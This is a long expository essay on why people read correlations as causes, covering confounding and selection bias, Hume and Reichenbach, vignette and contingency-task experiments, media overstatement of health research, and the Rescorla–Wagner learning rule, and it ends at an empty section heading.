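# Why People Read Correlations as Causes

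## Correlation, causation and the two errors people make

People often conclude that one thing causes another when all they know is that the two go together. Someone with a headache takes a pill, feels better an hour later and decides that the pill worked. It may have, but many headaches pass within an hour anyway, and the recovery would look the same either way. Psychologists have tested this kind of reasoning with invented patients, invented studies and moving shapes on a screen. They agree that it is common but disagree about where it comes from and how often it is a mistake.

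Two things are correlated, or associated, when they vary together, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. When the mercury in a barometer drops, for example, a storm is more likely. Causation concerns what happens when somebody changes something. Pushing the mercury down by hand does not bring a storm, because a fall in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Setting a variable from outside, instead of observing its value, is called an intervention. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) matches correlation with prediction and causation with intervention, and uses notation that distinguishes them. P(storm | low mercury) is the probability of a storm on days when the mercury is low, and P(storm | do(low mercury)) is the probability when someone has forced the mercury down.

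Association and causation can point in opposite directions. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a hypothetical case in which aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, yet patients on aspirin die at one and a half times the rate of other patients because doctors prescribe it mainly to people already at high risk. A physician who mistook the higher death rate for the drug's effect would withhold aspirin from the people it protects. That rate comes from comparing people who took aspirin with people who did not, whereas the drug's effect is the difference between how the same group would fare if everyone in it took aspirin and if nobody did.

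### What can lie behind an association

Suppose a survey finds that boys who play more video games are also more aggressive in the playground. Let X be the playing and Y the aggression, and let an arrow from one thing to another mean that intervening on the first would change the second. Any of the following could produce the survey's result, and several may be true at once.

- X → Y. Playing the games makes boys more aggressive.
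- X ← Y. Aggressive boys seek out the games.
- X ← Z → Y. A common cause, meaning a third factor that influences both, produces the association by itself. Boys whom adults leave alone all afternoon might play more and also fight more.
- X → S ← Y. Playing and aggression both affect which boys get into the survey (S), and the association exists only among those who got in.
- No arrow. The boys in this survey happened to fall out that way by chance.

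Selection is the least familiar of these. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, illustrates it with anxiety, weight and high blood pressure. Suppose anxiety and excess weight each raise blood pressure but are otherwise unrelated. In a made-up group of 100 people, 25 are anxious and heavy, 25 only anxious, 25 only heavy and 25 neither, and either condition is enough to cause high blood pressure. Among all 100, half of the anxious people are heavy and so are half of the calm ones. But in a clinic that sees only the 75 with high blood pressure, anxiety and weight are correlated. Half of the anxious patients are heavy, while all of the calm patients are, because a calm person who wasn't heavy wouldn't have high blood pressure. Epidemiologists call this selection bias. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) distinguishes it from confounding, which comes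 from a common cause, whereas selection bias comes from looking only at cases that share a common effect.

Chance is different because more data will usually expose it. To take figures from *Causal Inference*, if 57% of a huge population would die without a treatment, a sample of 20 people might easily give 50%. The gap tends to close as the sample grows. But when an association comes from a common cause, more data will show it more clearly.

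### Ice cream and crime

Invented figures for 100 hot days and 100 cold days in a town show how a common cause can produce a correlation. Ice cream sales are high on 80 of the hot days and 20 of the cold days. Crime depends on the weather but not on ice cream sales.

| | Days with high sales | Of these, crime high | Days with low sales | Of these, crime high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot days | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
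| Cold days | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All days | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

Within each kind of weather, high crime is equally common on high-sales days and other days. The bottom row combines all days, and there crime is high on 52% of high-sales days and 28% of the rest. This gap exists because most high-sales days are hot and most low-sales days are cold. Someone who saw only the bottom row might suspect that ice cream sales affect crime.

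Psychologists arrange observations like these in a two-by-two table with cells A, B, C and D. The candidate cause (here, high ice cream sales) is the event that might influence the outcome (here, high crime).

| | Outcome present (crime high) | Outcome absent (crime low) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate cause present (sales high) | A = 52 | B = 48 |
| Candidate cause absent (sales low) | C = 28 | D = 72 |

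The usual measure of the association is the contingency, written ΔP. It is the probability of the outcome when the candidate cause is present, minus its probability when the candidate cause is absent:

ΔP = A/(A + B) − C/(C + D) = 52/100 − 28/100 = 0.24

A positive ΔP means that the outcome is more common when the candidate cause is present, and a negative ΔP means that it is less common. When ΔP is zero, the contingency is null. For the hot days alone, ΔP is 48/80 − 12/20 = 0, and it is also zero for the cold days. The 0.24 therefore measures the association correctly but is a bad measure of the candidate cause's influence. ΔP describes the candidate cause's effect only if the other causes of the outcome operate equally whether or not the candidate cause is present. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) spell out this condition for patients who do and do not take a drug in *Instructing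 participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated*.

An intervention can create that condition. Suppose the town tosses a coin every morning. On heads it gives ice cream away until sales are high, and on tails it keeps the stalls shut. About half of the heads days will be hot, and so will about half of the tails days. Crime will be high on roughly 40% of each, so the association will be gone. This works even if nobody suspects the weather, because the coin has no connection with the weather or any other cause of crime. *Causal Inference* describes the same method on a pavement. A person flips a coin as each pedestrian approaches, looks up at the sky on heads and straight ahead on tails, and counts how many pedestrians look up. If 55% look up on heads and 1% on tails, seeing someone look up causes people to do the same. Governments sometimes randomize too. Ambuehl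 and colleagues cite the military draft lottery that Joshua Angrist used in 1990 to estimate the effects of serving in the army, since the draw broke the usual link between military service and social background.

### Hume's problem and Reichenbach's principle

Even a perfect experiment gives us only more observations of one event following another. The Scottish philosopher David Hume illustrated this with billiard balls in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*. An observer sees one ball reach another and then sees the second ball move, but he doesn't see a tie between the two events. "All events seem entirely loose and separate," Hume wrote. After his first collision, the observer can say only that one event followed the other. He calls them connected once he has seen many collisions, although the later ones contained nothing that the first one lacked. The only change is that he now expects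 the second event when he sees the first. Hume thought this habit of expectation was the source of the idea of cause.

Ichien and Cheng, in *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century*, restate this as a problem for psychology. People observe which candidate causes are present and whether the outcome occurs, but the outcome reflects all of its causes together. The reasoner has to infer which part of the outcome one cause produced, because observation doesn't separate it from what the other causes produced.

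Many people feel that they see causes directly, and the psychologist Albert Michotte thought he had shown that they do. In his best-known display, from the 1940s, shape A slides across a screen until it touches shape B, then A stops and B moves off. Viewers report that A launched B. Ichien and Cheng point to another of his experiments, in which B moves back and forth before A arrives. The display is identical to the first from the moment of contact, but viewers no longer have the impression of launching. Ichien and Cheng argue that if causation were visible, it should stay visible when a second possible cause is present, as an apple in a bowl stays visible when someone adds another apple. This argument is not quite conclusive, because busy surroundings can also hide visible things. Their other argument avoids this problem. If someone films a collision between two balls, A and B, with the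 camera moving alongside one ball, then alongside the other, then at half speed, viewers will name A as the cause in one film, B in another and both in the third, even though all three films show the same event in Newtonian physics.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach held that an association is good evidence about causes, even if causes are never in the data. "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause," he wrote in *The Direction of Time*, in a passage quoted in Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*. The passage gives the example of two lamps in a room going out at once. People look for a blown fuse rather than suppose that both bulbs failed together by chance. Papineau states the principle more generally, as the claim that if two quantities are correlated, either one causes the other, perhaps through intermediate steps, or they have a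 common cause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's theatre troupe example with numbers. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad on one night in ten. Each has an 80% chance of falling ill when the food is bad and a 10% chance when it is good, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The association disappears among nights with bad food and among nights with good food, just as the link between ice cream and crime disappeared within each kind of weather. The principle applies to the general pattern, not to each evening. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 88%, so they sometimes fall ill separately on the same night.

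The principle guarantees that a correlation between X and Y has a causal source but does not identify it. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both. Measuring other variables can narrow this down. In Papineau's example, blood pressure is correlated with both anxiety and weight, but weight is not correlated with anxiety. If blood pressure caused anxiety, heavier people would tend to be more anxious, because they have higher blood pressure. They are not, which suggests that anxiety raises blood pressure. This conclusion holds only if nothing outside the study causes both, and Papineau notes that social class plausibly might.

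The principle has exceptions, including selected cases, like those at the clinic, and steady trends. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with a high value of one tend to have a high value of the other, without any causal link. Defenders of the principle answer that successive years are not independent samples, so this is not the kind of correlation Reichenbach meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same answer might also rule out the theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. The absence of an association also doesn't prove the absence of an effect. A contraceptive pill might promote blood clots directly but also prevent them by preventing pregnancies, which promote clots, and the two influences could cancel out.

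Still, for most purposes an association is evidence that some causal link exists, and the classroom slogan that correlation does not equal causation can hide this. The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, for example, was correlational. Stevens, Witkow and Isbell (2025), in *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology*, asked students what followed from a correlation between mood and social media use, and 31% answered that a causal relationship was not possible in either direction. Those students had learned not to treat a correlation as proof of causation, but they wrongly took it to rule causation out.

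### Two errors

Popular discussion of correlation and causation tends to treat two errors as one, though psychologists study them with different experiments. In one, a person infers a particular causal claim from a real association. Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal theory error in college students’ understanding of science studies* that such a claim is consistent with the evidence. But rival claims are consistent with it too, and the person has not considered them.

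Researchers test for this error with vignettes, which are short written accounts of a study. In *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research*, Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke (2015) gave people accounts of research on topics such as video games and aggression. Some accounts described an experiment with random assignment, and others described a survey. Readers then chose which conclusions followed: that games cause aggression, that aggression causes game playing, or only that boys who play more tend to be more aggressive. Only the experiment justified a causal conclusion, but most readers drew causal conclusions from the survey, as often as they did from the experiment.

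The other error is the causal illusion, in which a person judges that a candidate cause affects an outcome although the observed contingency is null. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a pill. Of 100 patients who take it, 80 recover, and 80 of 100 who don't take it also recover. Many patients took the pill and recovered (cell A), but ΔP is 0.80 − 0.80, or zero.

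To test for the illusion, experimenters usually ask participants to imagine that they are doctors. Participants see the records of invented patients one at a time, typically 40 to 50 of them, and learn whether each patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. They then rate the drug's effectiveness, often from 0 to 100. In a recent experiment of this type, Barreiro and colleagues showed people the records of 48 patients with headaches. Of the 24 patients who took the drug, 18 recovered, as did 18 of the 24 who did not take it. The average rating was about 53 in one group of participants and 55 in another that had received different instructions.

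Ratings like these, made on a scale that starts at zero, can err in only one direction, so even random guessing produces an average above zero. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* reports that such scales do exaggerate the illusion. People reliably misjudge a contingency of zero, but *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that their ratings follow the direction of a real positive or negative contingency and are sensitive to its strength.

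In the vignette experiments, people are told about the association and only have to decide what it means. In the patient task, they have to work out from a series of cases whether there is an association at all, and they may get that wrong before they consider causes. An explanation of one error may therefore have little to do with the other. The person with the headache could be making both errors, because he has seen only cell A and has not asked what else might have ended the pain.

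Psychologists have offered four main explanations. In the associative learning view, the mental link between a candidate cause and an outcome strengthens each time they occur together, and people read the strength of that link as the strength of the cause. Other researchers regard the judgments as reasonable inferences from limited data. They have developed measures of what a sensible reasoner would conclude, including causal power and causal support, which can differ from ΔP. A third explanation is that people rely on prior beliefs about mechanisms, accepting a causal reading mainly when they can already imagine how X would bring about Y. The fourth is based on how people interpret conversation. A listener who hears that X "is linked to" Y assumes that the speaker had a reason for mentioning it, and infers that the reason is that X causes Y.

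## How often people draw causal conclusions from correlational studies

All four explanations start from the observation that people often read a real association as a cause. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues tested this most directly, in three experiments using vignettes. According to Seifert and colleagues, the researchers recruited people in restaurants. Each person read one of four versions of a vignette, which differed in the direction of the association (positive or negative) and the design of the study. *Correlation vs causation* (Dolan, 2026) lists the topics as video games and aggression, self-esteem and academic performance, and pornography and marital satisfaction.

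Bleske-Rechek later described the self-esteem vignettes in *The Other Crisis in Psychology* (Quillette, 2019). In the survey version, the researchers only measured students' self-esteem and academic performance. In the experimental version, they randomly assigned some students to receive messages that promoted self-esteem, then measured everyone's performance. Both versions ended with the statement that the study had revealed a positive correlation between self-esteem and academic performance. Participants then chose from the same kinds of conclusion as in the video game vignettes.

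In Seifert and colleagues' summary, 63% of people across the three topics drew causal conclusions from the non-experimental version, and the same percentage did so from the experimental version. More than a third of the people who read about an experiment therefore did not draw the causal conclusion it justified. Readers seem to have given the design little weight. The vignettes may have encouraged this, since someone who answered from the closing sentence alone would have treated both versions alike. Willett, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh, notes that researchers have concentrated on mistaken causal judgments about observational studies and have seldom asked whether people know that experiments support causal claims better.

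Participants readily concluded that self-esteem improves grades but were much less likely to conclude that good grades raise self-esteem. A correlation is the same in both directions, so nothing in the vignette favored either conclusion, and participants must have had the preference before they read it. According to Bleske-Rechek, research on the question suggests instead that academic success comes first, if the two are causally connected.

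Participants with more education were about as likely to make the error as those with less. In two studies of 200 and 342 people, Perrin (2024) found that those who were good with numbers misread correlations as causes less often. The results are compatible because years of schooling and skill with numbers are different things. Perrin attributes the advantage to better scientific reasoning, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be numerate, so some other difference between more and less numerate people could be responsible.

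Seifert and colleagues review two studies of college students that suggest different conclusions. In one, Norris and colleagues found that only about a third of students could correctly tell causal statements from correlational ones in general science texts. This is partly a test of reading, because a student can misread "is associated with" as a causal claim before even considering the study's design.

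Steffens and colleagues got a more encouraging result with students who read reports of health research. The students were more likely to reject causal claims, such as the claim that school lunches cause childhood obesity, when the study was correlational. But every report explained that random assignment rules out alternative explanations and stated whether the study's procedure did so. Seifert and colleagues think these explanations may have made students look better at avoiding the error than they are. The study tested whether students would apply a rule they had just been given, while the people in the restaurants had to supply the rule themselves.

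### Scientists, press offices and journalists

People with research training also make causal claims from correlational evidence. Seifert and colleagues cite a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that reported an association between optimism and long life and concluded that optimism "promotes health and longevity." The association could also arise because optimistic people are healthier to begin with, or richer.

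In *Does the Language Fit the Evidence*, Gunseor and Bleske-Rechek (2018) examined how often psychology researchers make causal claims that their studies don't clearly support. They read the titles and abstracts of 660 posters from a 2015 convention of the Association for Psychological Science and 651 articles from 11 journals. In both samples, over half used clear causal language, but fewer than half of those described a design or findings that clearly justified it. So at least a quarter of the abstracts made causal claims without clear support.

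Other fields have similar problems. *Watch your language*, a review of veterinary research, cites earlier counts in which causal language appeared in 31% of observational studies of obesity and nutrition, and in 60% of social work studies whose designs did not warrant a firm causal conclusion. In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) examined 60 studies that the medical journal *The BMJ* published in 2018. Each study followed people over time to relate an exposure to an outcome. Of the 60 papers, 48% used causal language throughout, 32% avoided it throughout, and 20% were inconsistent.

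Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerating research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories about them. For correlational research, they rated the main claim on a seven-point scale, with "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" higher, and "increases cancer risk" at the top. They counted a release or story as exaggerated when its claim was stronger than the paper's.

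| Correlational research only | Number | Claim stronger than the paper's |
|---|---|---|
| All press releases | 182 | 33% |
| All news stories | 261 | 39% |
| Stories whose press release was exaggerated | 92 | 81% |
| Stories whose press release was not exaggerated | 169 | 18% |

The 81% applies only to stories whose press release had already overstated the finding, and the rate for all stories is about half that. The table also doesn't give the share of releases or stories that drew a causal conclusion from correlational data, because Sumner and colleagues compared each one with the original paper. If researchers wrote in a survey paper that wine "increases" cancer risk and the press office repeated it, the repetition did not count as exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues warn that their rates are probably underestimates for this reason. Yet *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*,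 an analysis of medical news for German physicians, restates the 33% and 39% as the shares of press releases and news reports that interpreted association studies causally.

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases, which suggests that journalists copied it. This is plausible because reporters short of time rely heavily on press releases. But Sumner and colleagues' study is also observational, and press officers and journalists may have overstated the same findings independently. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that press offices have since become more careful.

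Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, checked for overstatement in research papers as well as in news coverage. They examined the 50 health studies whose news coverage people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, along with 64 media articles about them. Two reviewers independently judged how well each study supported a causal conclusion and whether the language was stronger than the evidence justified, and a third reviewer made the final decision. They judged the language too strong in 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles. They also rated the causal evidence as weak or very weak in 70% of the studies, and as strong or very strong in only 6%.

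Haber and colleagues caution that these articles probably do not represent research or journalism in general, since people may share the boldest claims most. But many readers saw them, and such reports can have consequences. Haber and colleagues cite an estimate that 200,000 patients in Britain temporarily stopped taking statins, a type of heart drug, after the press covered two studies associating the drugs with high rates of side effects. Both research teams later withdrew their conclusions, acknowledging that they had overstated the causal evidence.

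### Causal questions in correlational language

Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020) argue in *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology* that researchers can avoid causal words and still draw causal conclusions. In their view, psychologists who cannot run an experiment still want to know about causes, but the norms of their field discourage them from admitting it. They therefore draw the conclusion implicitly and never state the assumptions behind it. If this is right, measuring the error by counting causal words will miss these cases.

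*The Correlation-Causation Taboo* (Neuroskeptic, 2020) describes one of Grosz and colleagues' examples, a highly cited 2011 study showing that children with better self-control had better health and social outcomes as adults. The paper never claimed to have shown causation, and its title presented the work as a study of prediction. But researchers who only wanted to predict how children would turn out would have tried many predictors. Concentrating on self-control makes sense if one believes that it affects the outcome, and the study would probably have been cited less if readers had thought it had no bearing on causes. Grosz and colleagues found unstated causal claims in three other influential papers as well. "Making explicit causal inference taboo does not stop people from doing it," they write, adding that people then do it less openly and with less skill.

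According to *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, psychologists frequently draw policy conclusions from non-experimental research, often in the same discussion sections where they warn readers against causal conclusions. Such policy advice relies on causal claims. For example, a recommendation to teach children self-control to improve their health would be pointless unless self-control affected health.

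If Grosz and colleagues are right, counts of causal words miss many causal conclusions. They may also wrongly flag some legitimate ones, depending on what can justify a causal claim. In the Quillette essay, Bleske-Rechek discusses the correlation between reports of microaggressions (small everyday slights) and poor mental health. She accepts that the slights may well do harm but holds that the causal inference is not valid without a true experiment. Grosz and colleagues think researchers can sometimes reach a causal conclusion without one if they have enough evidence to rule out the other explanations, though they call this very difficult.

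In her own essay, Bleske-Rechek makes the kind of argument that Grosz and colleagues defend. A well-known 1995 study found that children whose parents spoke to them more went on to have larger vocabularies, and many educators concluded that the talking caused the difference. Bleske-Rechek replies that children raised by their biological parents resemble them in verbal ability, but children raised by adoptive parents do not. She argues that shared genes therefore explain the link better. Whether or not she is right, this is a causal conclusion from non-experimental data, and she reaches it by comparing the predictions of rival explanations.

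The strict rule is still fair for scoring the restaurant vignettes, which described a single survey and gave readers no way to rule out other explanations. It is less suitable for journal articles, because their authors may have measured other possible causes or be relying on earlier experiments. Some of the causal language that reviewers have counted as unjustified could therefore be defensible.

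### Why there is no single rate

Estimates of how often people read correlations as causes vary widely. According to a review by Seifert and colleagues, Mueller and Coon found that students in an introductory psychology class misinterpreted correlational findings 28% of the time, while 67% to 76% of the adults in Xiong and colleagues' study of charts endorsed causal claims. The studies differed in their participants and topics as well as their questions, so the gap between these figures does not show how much the form of the question matters.

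Seifert and colleagues' own experiment is more informative on this point because the same 97 psychology students, all in their third or fourth year of college, answered several kinds of question. In one exercise, they read that 84% of the best-paid workers had taken Algebra 2, an advanced high school course, and that 20 American states had responded by making it a graduation requirement. Of these students, 63% called this a good decision. The restaurant figure was also 63%, but it measured something different. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, a 2025 article, cites the algebra figure as the share of participants who accepted a causal claim on correlational evidence alone, but a student could favor the requirement for other reasons. Among those who found the study convincing or approved of the decision, 35% explained that foundational math is beneficial,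 which might be a good reason to require algebra whatever the study found.

The worksheet then led the students through alternative explanations and asked whether each of three causal diagrams made sense. Among students who had initially accepted the claim or the decision, 66% said that a diagram in which algebra leads to better jobs made sense, compared with 75% of those who had rejected both. The difference was not statistically significant, so agreement with this diagram did not distinguish the skeptics from the others. The skeptics probably meant that algebra could lead to better jobs, which they could believe while still thinking that the study failed to show it. Most students in both groups also accepted a diagram in which being smart leads to both algebra and a good job.

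In another task, the students read short news reports of correlational studies. One described a survey of 450 students in which those who listened to music while studying scored higher on exams, and the researchers advised students to listen to music. Participants rated how well the study supported its claim on a five-point scale, and 48% rated it above the midpoint. They also wrote what was good and bad about the study. One student rated both the quality of a study and its support for the claim at four out of five, then wrote that "as a correlation study, it can't determine cause." The rating counts as an error even though the comment is correct.

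Seifert and colleagues suggest that students took "support" to mean that the evidence was consistent with the claim, which it was. After a short lesson on alternative explanations, the average number of valid objections in the written answers rose immediately from 1.25 to 1.56, out of a possible four, but the ratings of support stayed about the same until a week later.

Each question format can distort the measured rate. A list of conclusions suggests a causal statement to people who might never have thought of it, and some may tick it because it sounds true rather than because they think it follows from the study. A yes-or-no question has no option for someone who thinks a causal link is likely but unproven. Open answers avoid these problems but depend on what people think to mention. A student who complains only about sample size may still doubt the causal claim, and asking what is "bad"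 about a study invites objections that the student would not have raised while reading the news.

The wording of a report also matters. Gershman and Ullman (2023) found in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* that people infer causes even from the phrase "is associated with." *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* describes a randomized quiz in which explanatory language strongly affected whether students judged a study to be causal.

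A low rate of causal conclusions does not prove that people reason well. Some students in the survey by Stevens, Witkow and Isbell thought that a correlation rules causation out. Such students would get full marks on a test that counts only unwarranted causal conclusions.

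## The view that causal illusions come from associative learning

A dog that hears a bell before every meal will soon salivate at the bell alone. Psychologists say that the dog has formed an association between the bell and the food, and that this association strengthens each time the two occur together. Helena Matute, Fernando Blanco, Miguel Vadillo, David Shanks and others have argued that people learn about causes in a similar way. On this view, people judge whether a pill works by how strongly they associate it with recovery, not by calculating ΔP. This usually works well, because causes and their effects tend to occur together. But two unrelated things will also often occur together if both are common, so people can come to associate them strongly too.

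This view explains the causal illusion better than it explains the vignette results. Associative learning requires a series of cases, and a person who reads one sentence about self-esteem and grades hasn't seen a series.

### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from the contingency task, in which people see the records of invented patients one at a time and then rate a drug. In many experiments the drug is Batatrim and the disease is Lindsay Syndrome, neither of which exists. Before seeing each outcome, participants in some versions also predict whether the patient will recover.

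The experimenters choose the number of each kind of patient in advance. Suppose there are 120 patients.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | A = 80 | B = 20 | 80% |
| Did not take the drug | C = 16 | D = 4 | 80% |

ΔP is 80/100 − 16/20, or zero, so these records contain no evidence that the drug works. But participants see the 120 records in random order rather than in a table, and two thirds of the records show a patient who took the drug and got better.

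### Common outcomes and common causes

In this table 80% of all patients recover (the outcome density) and 83% take the drug (the cause density). High values of either make people rate a useless drug more favorably. Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, measured both effects in the same 85 people. Each participant judged four drugs after seeing 40 patients for each, and recovery was always equally likely with or without the drug. For two of the drugs, half of the patients took the drug, and the recovery rate was 20% for one and 80% for the other. For the other two, half of the patients recovered, and 20% took the drug in one case and 80% in the other.

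| What varied | Average rating at 20% | Average rating at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who recovered | 18.6 | 43.7 |
| Share of patients who took the drug | 31.3 | 43.5 |

Two further experiments, with 96 and 97 people, gave similar results. Outcome density had a larger and more reliable effect than cause density each time. In the first experiment, participants judged two of the drugs in one session and the other two at least three days later. Cause density clearly affected the ratings of people who saw the cause-density comparison in their first session, but not of those who saw it in their second. An earlier experiment by Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, which Shankar and colleagues set out to replicate, found an effect of cause density only when recovery was common.

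The outcome-density effect may help explain which useless treatments become popular. Back pain often goes away by itself, and Matute and colleagues report that alternative practitioners provide 40% of primary care for it in the United States. People seldom use alternative medicine for conditions that rarely improve without treatment.

Raising either density adds cases to cell A, where the drug and recovery coincide, and people give this cell extra weight. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) cites a meta-analysis by Perales and Shanks in which giving cell A the most weight, followed by B, C and D, best fitted people's ratings. Matute and colleagues point out that advertisers of miracle cures exploit this by presenting customers who used the product and got better. The advertisers leave out the people who got better without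 it, who belong in cell C.

### How people who act often mislead themselves

Outside the laboratory, people usually decide how often the candidate cause is present. Some experiments reproduce this by letting participants choose which patients get the drug. The outcomes follow a schedule that doesn't depend on their choices, so the drug has no effect, but the participants determine the cause density.

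When participants decide which patients get a drug, many give it to nearly everyone. In the first of two experiments in Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute's *Thinking fast and biased* (2026), 200 people each saw 30 patients and decided whether to give each one the drug. Patients had an 80% chance of recovery with or without it. Half of the participants gave it to at least 28 patients, and 87 gave it to all 30. These 87 people never saw an untreated patient, so they could not know how many would have recovered anyway. The drug's average rating was 66 out of 100. People who used the drug more often tended to rate it more highly, with a correlation of 0.63.

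That correlation could arise because people keep using a drug they think works, but Matute and colleagues describe experiments showing that frequent use also raises the ratings. In one, some participants chose how to treat patients, while each of the others watched the same sequence of treatments and outcomes as one of those making the choices. The two groups gave similar ratings. In another, the experimenters gave some people a large supply of the drug and others a small one. How much of the drug participants used, or saw used, affected their ratings more than whether they treated the patients themselves. Pride in their own decisions therefore can't account for most of the illusion.

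Other influences on behavior can have the same result. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) told one group that an ineffective drug had side effects. People usually overestimate how well such a drug works, but this group used it less often and did not. An ineffective remedy may therefore be especially likely to seem effective when it is harmless, because people have no side effects to make them stop taking it.

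Information about earlier patients can have a similar influence. In *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, one group read that eight of ten patients who took the drug had recovered, and another read that eight of ten who had not taken it had recovered. As the title indicates, this prior knowledge could produce an illusion of causality by changing how people acted.

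This may also partly explain the finding that depressed people are less prone to the illusion. Depressed participants act less often in these experiments, so they see more of what happens when they do nothing. Matute and colleagues report that people also detect a null contingency more accurately if the experimenter asks them to test the drug by withholding it about half the time.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

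The associative view has a mathematical form, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 as a theory of animal conditioning. After each case, the strength of a link changes according to this rule:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

- V is the strength of the link between one cue and the outcome. A cue is anything present that might signal the outcome, such as the drug.
- ΔV is the change in that strength after one patient. (The Δ means "change in" and has nothing to do with ΔP.)
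- α and β are learning rates between 0 and 1. The first depends on how noticeable the cue is and the second on how noticeable the outcome is.
- λ is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not.
- ΣV is the total strength, before the outcome appears, of all the cues present. It serves as a prediction of recovery.

The term in parentheses is the prediction error, or how far the outcome differed from what the existing links predicted. A recovery strengthens the links a lot if it is surprising and hardly at all if it is expected.

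Besides the drug, the rule needs a second cue, the background, which stands for everything that is the same for all patients, such as the hospital and the body's ability to heal itself. A cue's strength can change only when the cue is present, so the background's strength can change with every patient, but the drug's only with treated patients.

Suppose α is 0.4 for the drug and 0.2 for the background, and β is 0.5. After each treated patient, the drug's strength changes by 0.2 times the error, and the background's by 0.1 times the error. The first six patients might go like this:

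| Patient | Prediction (ΣV) | Error (λ − ΣV) | Drug's strength afterward | Background's strength afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drug, recovered | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2. Drug, recovered | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 3. No drug, recovered | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 4. Drug, recovered | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 5. Drug, not recovered | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 6. Drug, recovered | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

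The first recovery is completely unexpected, so both links grow, and the drug's grows twice as much because the drug is more noticeable. The third patient recovers without the drug, which strengthens only the background's link. The fifth patient's failure to recover weakens both links. After six patients, the drug's link has a strength of 0.38, even though ΔP for these six is −0.20, since four of the five treated patients recovered and so did the only untreated one. The drug's link has grown because the drug was present at most of the recoveries, and one untreated patient was not enough to show that the background could account for them.

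More untreated patients eventually correct this. In the 120-patient table, 80% of them recover, and for them the background is the only cue. Their prediction errors average out to zero only when the background's strength is 0.8. For treated patients, the errors average out when the background and the drug together have a strength of 0.8. If the background already supplies all of that, nothing is left for the drug. In general, as long as β is the same for recoveries and failures, the strengths settle at

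V = P(recovery | no drug)

V(drug) = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug) = ΔP

So the rule eventually leads to the correct answer, and Shanks argued in 1995 that human learning of this kind can therefore count as rational. But it may take a long time. If patients keep arriving in the proportions of the table, the drug's average strength climbs to about 0.46 after a dozen patients, then falls to 0.32 after 48, 0.15 after 120 and 0.02 after 288. Most experiments use 40 to 50 patients, so on this account participants give their ratings while the illusion is still strong.

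The same arithmetic produces both density effects. If nearly everyone takes the drug, untreated patients are rare and the correction is slow. If recovery is rare, the drug gains less strength, and its average strength at a recovery rate of 20% is a quarter of what it is at 80%. When Matute and colleagues simulated the four combinations of high and low density, the strength took longest to reach zero when both densities were high, which is also when people show the strongest illusions.

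The rule produces this result with few parts, even though its inventors devised it for animals. It also explains why causes compete. If another cue already predicts recovery well, the prediction error is small and the drug gains little associative strength. Researchers have found this effect in both people and animals.

The rule predicts the relative sizes of the density effects less well. With the learning rates used here, the two changes that Shankar and colleagues made should each raise the drug's average strength by 0.13 after 40 patients. In their experiment, higher outcome density raised the ratings by 25 points, and higher cause density raised them by only 12. This mismatch isn't decisive, because other learning rates would give somewhat different figures. Shankar and colleagues also found that showing the treatment on the screen before or after the recovery made little difference.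 A learner who simply linked the first event to the second would have learned different things from the two orders, but participants seem to have treated the drug as the possible cause in both.

### Does the illusion fade with experience?

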